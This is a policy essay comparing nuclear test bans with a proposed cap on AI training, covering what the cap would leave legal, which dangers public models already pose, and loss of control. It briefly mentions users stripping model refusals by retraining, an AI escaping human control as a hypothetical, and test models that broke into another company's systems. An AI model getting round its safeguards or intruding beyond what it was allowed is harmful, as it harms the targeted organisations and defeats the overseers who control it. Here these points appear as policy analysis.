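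The United States could not safely pause AI development alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think another developer would probably reach the same level within a couple of years if both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere. The 1963 treaty had a similar weakness, since France and China went on to test hydrogen bombs. The position is somewhat better for AI, because the United States and China control most of the world's AI computing power and could deny chips to countries that refused to join.

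### What each cap leaves legal

A test ban permits a great deal of weapons work, as a training cap would for AI. The table pairs the closest equivalents under the 1996 treaty and the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Legal under the test ban | Nearest equivalent under the AI draft | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Remanufacturing tested warheads | Copying and running existing models | Digital copies are exact and cost almost nothing |
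| Simulating a new design | Training a small model with approved methods | A simulation gives a prediction; training gives a working model |
| Modifying a tested warhead | Further training of an older model, up to 10²³ FLOP | A developer can measure the improvement at once |
| Putting an old warhead on a new missile | Giving an old model better tools, better instructions or more computing time | The changes can help a model solve problems it could not solve before |

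The activities that a test ban leaves legal have kept old weapons in service and produced modest variations on them. Designers who wanted to go much further would have to trust calculations they couldn't check with a nuclear test, and this uncertainty is much of the reason the ban limits new designs. AI developers who change an existing model can test whether it performs better. The activities that a training cap leaves legal are therefore more likely to produce real advances.

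The clearest example is extra computation during inference, which means running a finished model. Recent "reasoning" models often give better answers when they use more computing time on a problem. As with other uses of a finished model, a government might still control the most demanding work if that work needed a monitored data centre.

Better tools are harder to limit because a programmer can use ordinary software to connect a model to a search engine, a code tester or other copies of itself. Inspectors enforcing the draft's research ban would struggle to tell forbidden improvements from normal product development. India faced a similar difficulty in 1996 when it wanted the test ban to also cover laboratory work.

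Scher and colleagues point out that the United States has long restricted the publication of nuclear research. That is a precedent for limits on AI research, but the nuclear restrictions protected information held mostly by government programmes. AI methods circulate among companies, universities and hobbyists, and existing models can help find new methods. Barnett warns that once AI systems can do this research themselves, rules aimed at human researchers will be much less effective.

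### Dangers above and below the public floor

A cap on AI capability can't take away what people can already do with public models. Nuclear test bans had a similar limit, since a state could build a simple fission bomb without testing it. But other measures, especially control of fissile material, still made it hard to turn a published design into a bomb. Few comparable barriers prevent the misuse of a public AI model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove these safeguards with further training.

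The next table is a rough judgment of where the main dangers lie, because no test measures them directly.

| Danger | What public models already make possible | What a cap might still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation and fraudulent messages | Most of what users need | Little, apart from more persuasive systems |
| Surveillance and propaganda by governments | Much of the routine analysis and writing | Some gains in scale and accuracy |
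| Cyberattacks | A growing share of the work | Attacks that need better models than the public ones |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Some help, of uncertain value | Expert guidance beyond what public models can give |
| Job losses | Automation of many coding and office tasks | Automation of work that current models do badly |
| Loss of human control over AI | No convincing evidence of a system able to cause it | Most of the danger, if the cap holds |

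Publicly available models are quickly getting better at cyberattacks. The OpenAI test models that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 were not public. If public models stay six to seven months behind the most advanced ones at cyberattacks, people could download something similar in early 2027. A cap agreed after that would not remove this danger, because people would already have the models.

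For dangers already below the floor, Klyman and Piliero would regulate behaviour instead of trying to contain the technology. They cite a 2015 US-Chinese promise not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and a US-Soviet agreement on dangerous manoeuvres at sea. They also want companies to assess risks before releasing a model, and rival governments to share safety technology, as the United States once shared locks for nuclear weapons.

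Such rules could apply to public models, which a cap can't recall. But they work best on governments and companies that can be identified and punished. They would do little to stop an anonymous criminal, or an AI that had escaped human control, if one ever existed. Scher and colleagues also expect some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to be cheap to use in an attack and too difficult to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, they think attackers may have the advantage at first. A cap could give defenders time by keeping the threat roughly constant, though it would also deny them stronger models.

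Klyman and Piliero grant that governments can limit who builds the most advanced models, since few countries can supply the chips, but they think preventing misuse or spread after development will be "next to impossible". That difficulty is a strong reason not to treat a model like a warhead that guards can lock away, but it supports stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them.

The case for capping AI capability rests mainly on loss of control, the danger with the least direct evidence. Baker observes that governments negotiated nuclear verification after the danger of the weapons was clear, while some of the risks of AI remain speculative. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, argues for caution by citing the first atomic test. Physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but went ahead after calculating that this was extremely unlikely.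 The commentary says leading AI scientists who warn of extinction have made no such reassuring finding.

The precedent supports asking developers for evidence of safety, but governments can't use it to estimate how large the danger is. The physicists of 1945 could calculate how a nuclear reaction would behave in air. In 1949, Oppenheimer's committee could estimate the area a hydrogen bomb would devastate before anyone knew how to build one. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a much more capable model would do.
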